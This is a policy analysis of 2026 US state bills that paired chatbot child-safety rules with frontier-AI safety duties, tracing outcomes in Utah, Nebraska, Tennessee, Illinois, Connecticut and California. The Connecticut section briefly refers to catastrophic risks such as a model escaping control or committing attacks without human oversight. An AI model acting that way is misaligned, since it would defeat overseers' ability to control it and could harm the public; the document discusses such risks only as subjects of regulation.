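Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, sponsored the bundled bill, HB 286, and a separate chatbot bill, HB 438. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* cited a survey in which 90 percent of Utah voters supported safety protocols for AI developers. The survey question combined critical risks with child protection, so the result doesn't show whether voters cared about both.

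A Utah House committee backed HB 286 unanimously. On February 12, the White House sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials gave no legal reason. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, they had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to abandon the bill without offering changes that would satisfy them. The child-safety exemption in President Trump's December order did not protect HB 286, which also regulated frontier models.

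Fiefia connected the two halves in the House debate by telling Adam Raine's story. He said the company had rushed out the chatbot Adam used and had not followed its own safety protocols. This is an allegation, but it is a good argument for the bill because a duty to publish and follow a safety plan would address that failure. The majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and the House never took a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*.

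The memo may not have been the only cause. House leaders had cancelled an earlier floor vote that month over unresolved questions, although White House officials may have been talking to Fiefia by then. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning Utah think tank, objected that HB 286 went further than the California and New York laws and would be very hard to comply with.

The response of Utah's leaders largely fit the substitute argument. The Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, said regulating particular uses of AI would protect children better than regulating the underlying technology. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, called HB 438, the chatbot bill, the one "we're going to move forward with for sure". The House passed it 68 to 1. Although lawmakers had given up the frontier rules, the chatbot bill still fell three votes short in the Senate in the last days of the session, as KSL's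 *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported.

### Nebraska: a new text under the old number

Senator Tanya Storer introduced Nebraska's bundled bill, LB 1083, in January 2026. At the February hearing, she said the bill complied with Trump's order because the order let states regulate AI as it relates to minors, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. She spoke about a California teenager's suicide and about AI systems that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

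The bill drew an unusual group of supporters, including the Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the state attorney general's office. They probably would not all have supported a bill about biological weapons and escaped models, so this is good evidence that child safety can widen a coalition.

Nobody spoke against the bill, but industry groups objected in writing. Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Tech Nebraska, part of the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's mechanisms "overly broad". In a March letter, the trade association CCIA (2026) objected to combining frontier-model and child-safety rules in one bill, arguing that the two needed "fundamentally different regulatory approaches". CCIA preferred LB 1185, a chatbot bill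 by Senator Eliot Bostar that Google and Tech Nebraska also supported.

CCIA had a point about who should be responsible. A model's developer is often the right company to test whether the model can help make a weapon, while the company running a chatbot usually knows more about its young users. But Nebraska's bill already gave frontier developers and chatbot companies different duties. Only the plan's title and some general requirements applied to both.

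The committee then advanced an amended LB 1083 by 7 votes to 0. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), the amendment replaced the bill's entire text with a chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman that contained nothing about frontier models. The new text required chatbot companies to put users' psychological well-being ahead of profit, barred minors from chatbots with human-like features, and let users sue.

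The Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference had also testified for Murman's bill. The amendment gave them a stricter chatbot bill but removed everything the Secure AI Project had wanted on catastrophic risk. A coalition built around children may have little reason to defend a bill's frontier-risk provisions, especially if dropping them strengthens the protections for children.

The replacement also failed. On April 10, the Legislature passed Bostar's milder chatbot rules as part of the farm-data bill. LB 1083 was still waiting for a floor debate, and legislators indefinitely postponed it a week later, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Bundling got chatbot rules into law in Nebraska, but no frontier rules.

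Storer also proposed a study of AI's risks to public safety and how Nebraska should respond, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*. The study would keep the issue under consideration but impose no duties on anyone.

### Tennessee: 94 votes and no law

Tennessee's bundled bill went furthest. Fifteen of its 16 sponsors were Republicans, and no one voted against it in any House committee. The House passed it 94 to 0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). But the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and the bill was dead by April 24, as BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) shows.

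The White House seems to have handled this bill differently from Utah's. Doris told a state advisory council that the administration had reviewed it and that legislators had incorporated its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). Amendments limited the bill to large companies, excluded chatbots for video games and customer service, and narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. It isn't clear which of these changes the White House wanted. The review doesn't mean the White House endorsed the bill, and senators may still have worried about a federal challenge.

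In testimony to a Senate committee, the trade association NetChoice (2026) argued that the federal exemption for child safety would not protect the bill. It said the safety plans for frontier models fell "well outside" the exemption, even when combined with rules for children. NetChoice also doubted that the exemption covered the child-safety half, because a later White House framework favoured general laws protecting children over AI-specific rules. Doris thought the bill did qualify, since it concerned child safety and transparency and did not tell companies how to build models, but no court had to decide the question.

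NetChoice also warned that families could use a company's published safety plan against it in court, as a record of what it knew and had promised. The bill's supporters might see this as an advantage. This legal risk also helps explain why a company might resist a bill that only requires it to describe its own procedures.

Tennessee's governor signed a law on April 1 prohibiting companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to LexBlog (2026). A separate chatbot bill became law only as an instruction to study the subject, according to a list published by the State of Tennessee. The child-safety duties might therefore have failed even without the frontier duties.

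### Illinois kept the frontier half

On February 3, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed Illinois's bundled bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. By May she had moved her support to SB 315, which had no child-safety duties. The table compares the original text of SB 3261 with the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

| Duty | SB 3261, bundled | SB 315, enacted |
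|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not to use or release a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Outside audits of large frontier developers | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Publish a plan for protecting children from chatbot harm | Yes | No |
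| Report a child's death or injury linked to a chatbot | Within 15 days | No |

*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Edly-Allen attributed her change of bill to "recommendations and red lines" that came up in negotiations. She did not say whose red lines they were. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital and supported SB 315.

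The companies wanted states to have matching laws. According to MultiState, OpenAI promoted the shared template as the basis of a national standard and called this "reverse federalism". California's and New York's frontier laws have no child-safety part, so including one would have made Illinois's law different. But uniformity can't fully explain the omission, because Illinois kept the audits, which neither of the other laws requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 also prevents local governments from adding their own AI rules.

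The industry was divided over child-safety duties. Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the House version of Edly-Allen's original bill, kept those duties, and Anthropic supported it. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, so it may have had less to lose than OpenAI, which serves many teenagers.

Illinois therefore counts against both theories, because the child-safety duties neither carried the frontier duties into law nor replaced them. SB 315 was one of eight AI bills in the Senate's package, so legislators could also deal with different subjects separately. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that advocates called SB 315 only a first step, so supporters of frontier laws also hope that early laws will lead to further ones.

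### Connecticut's small frontier provision

Connecticut enacted child-safety and frontier-AI duties in one law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) sets rules for companion chatbots, social media, hiring software and labels for AI-generated content, and it protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk.

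By January 1, 2027, large developers must set up a way for staff who work on these risks to report them anonymously. They must update whoever made the report on the investigation, and share reports with the company's directors at least quarterly. A director accused in a report must not see it. This reporting system could be useful because outsiders may not learn about a dangerous internal test unless an employee speaks up.

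But the penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. A court order to comply, which the attorney general can also seek, is probably a more serious threat because it stays in force during an appeal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, Connecticut borrowed the language of frontier AI laws "but not the full architecture". The law does not require safety plans, incident reports or audits.

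The definition of catastrophic risk also omits one of the three dangers listed in California's law, a model's escape from control. It covers only models that help with weapons or that commit attacks or crimes without human oversight, so an employee worried about an escape would have to connect it to one of those two dangers.

Governor Ned Lamont's veto threat helped defeat a broader AI bill in 2025. In 2026, legislators instead assembled 39 narrower sections, including the whistleblower provision. Connecticut shows that a frontier duty can pass inside a child-safety law, at least when the duty is small and the law already covers many other subjects.

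### California's audits changed subject

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged two competing ballot initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it included age checks for users, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and "independent safety audits". A few months earlier, negotiators had removed outside audits from SB 53.

The initiative revived the method for a different danger. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that auditors would have looked for risks to minors and reported to the state attorney general. They would not have checked whether a model could help make a weapon or escape control. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child-safety groups thought the measure would still protect companies from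 accountability.

The partners put the initiative on hold. In March, Common Sense Media welcomed a bill by Padilla and two Assembly members in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). SB 1119, the state's stricter chatbot law, kept the audits. California therefore requires audits of chatbots for children but not of frontier models.

SB 1119's chatbot audits may still help frontier rules later, because they should give regular work to the auditors on California's planned state register, which a future frontier law could also use. This is probably the best example of a child-safety law creating something that frontier rules might need. But frontier audits require different skills, and an auditor who can judge how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager may know nothing about viruses or cyberattacks.

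### Which duties travelled

Child-safety legislation carried very little frontier regulation into law.

| State | What happened to the bundled proposal | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Unanimous committee support, but no final House vote | Neither the bundled bill nor the chatbot bill |
| Nebraska | Committee replaced it with a chatbot bill, which also failed | Chatbot rules, in a farm-data bill |
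| Tennessee | Passed the House 94 to 0 and died in the Senate | A chatbot study and a ban on advertising AI as a therapist |
| Illinois | Sponsor moved to a frontier-only bill | Frontier duties, including audits |
| Connecticut | Passed as part of an online-safety law | Chatbot rules and whistleblower protection |

Whistleblower protection was the only frontier duty that passed in the same law as rules for children. Illinois enacted requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits after the child-safety part was dropped. The ban on releasing dangerous models did not become law anywhere, with or without child-safety rules.

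The argument that child-safety laws substitute for frontier-risk laws fits Nebraska best and California worst. California and New York each enacted both chatbot rules and a frontier law in 2025. They were the first two states to regulate companion chatbots, and they are two of the three with full frontier-risk laws. That would be surprising if passing one kind of law usually made legislators less willing to pass the other. But both are large states whose legislatures consider many AI bills, and a smaller legislature with a short session may have to choose.

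The stepping-stone argument has some support within child safety. California went from SB 243 to the much stricter SB 1119 in under a year. But no state appears to have expanded a chatbot law into a frontier-risk law. The oldest chatbot laws date only from 2025, so it is early to expect one.

Four failed bills are also weak evidence that bundling hurts a bill's chances. If each bill independently had a 12 percent chance of becoming law, the rate for AI bills in the 2025 state sessions, all four would fail about 60 percent of the time. The votes in Utah and Tennessee suggest that bundling can win over Republican legislators, but they don't show that those legislators would have supported the frontier provisions alone.

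Politics makes the comparison even harder. The three bundled bills that died without producing a frontier law were in Republican-led states, where White House opposition probably had more influence. Illinois is led by Democrats, and its frontier-only bill had the support of two leading developers. A better test would be for one Republican-led legislature to consider both kinds of bill in the same year, with similar sponsors and opponents, but none of these states did that in 2026. Some may try again to pass frontier rules, as California did after the veto of its first frontier bill. Fiefia plans to keep working on Utah's proposal with industry, and KSL expects a narrower version in the next session.
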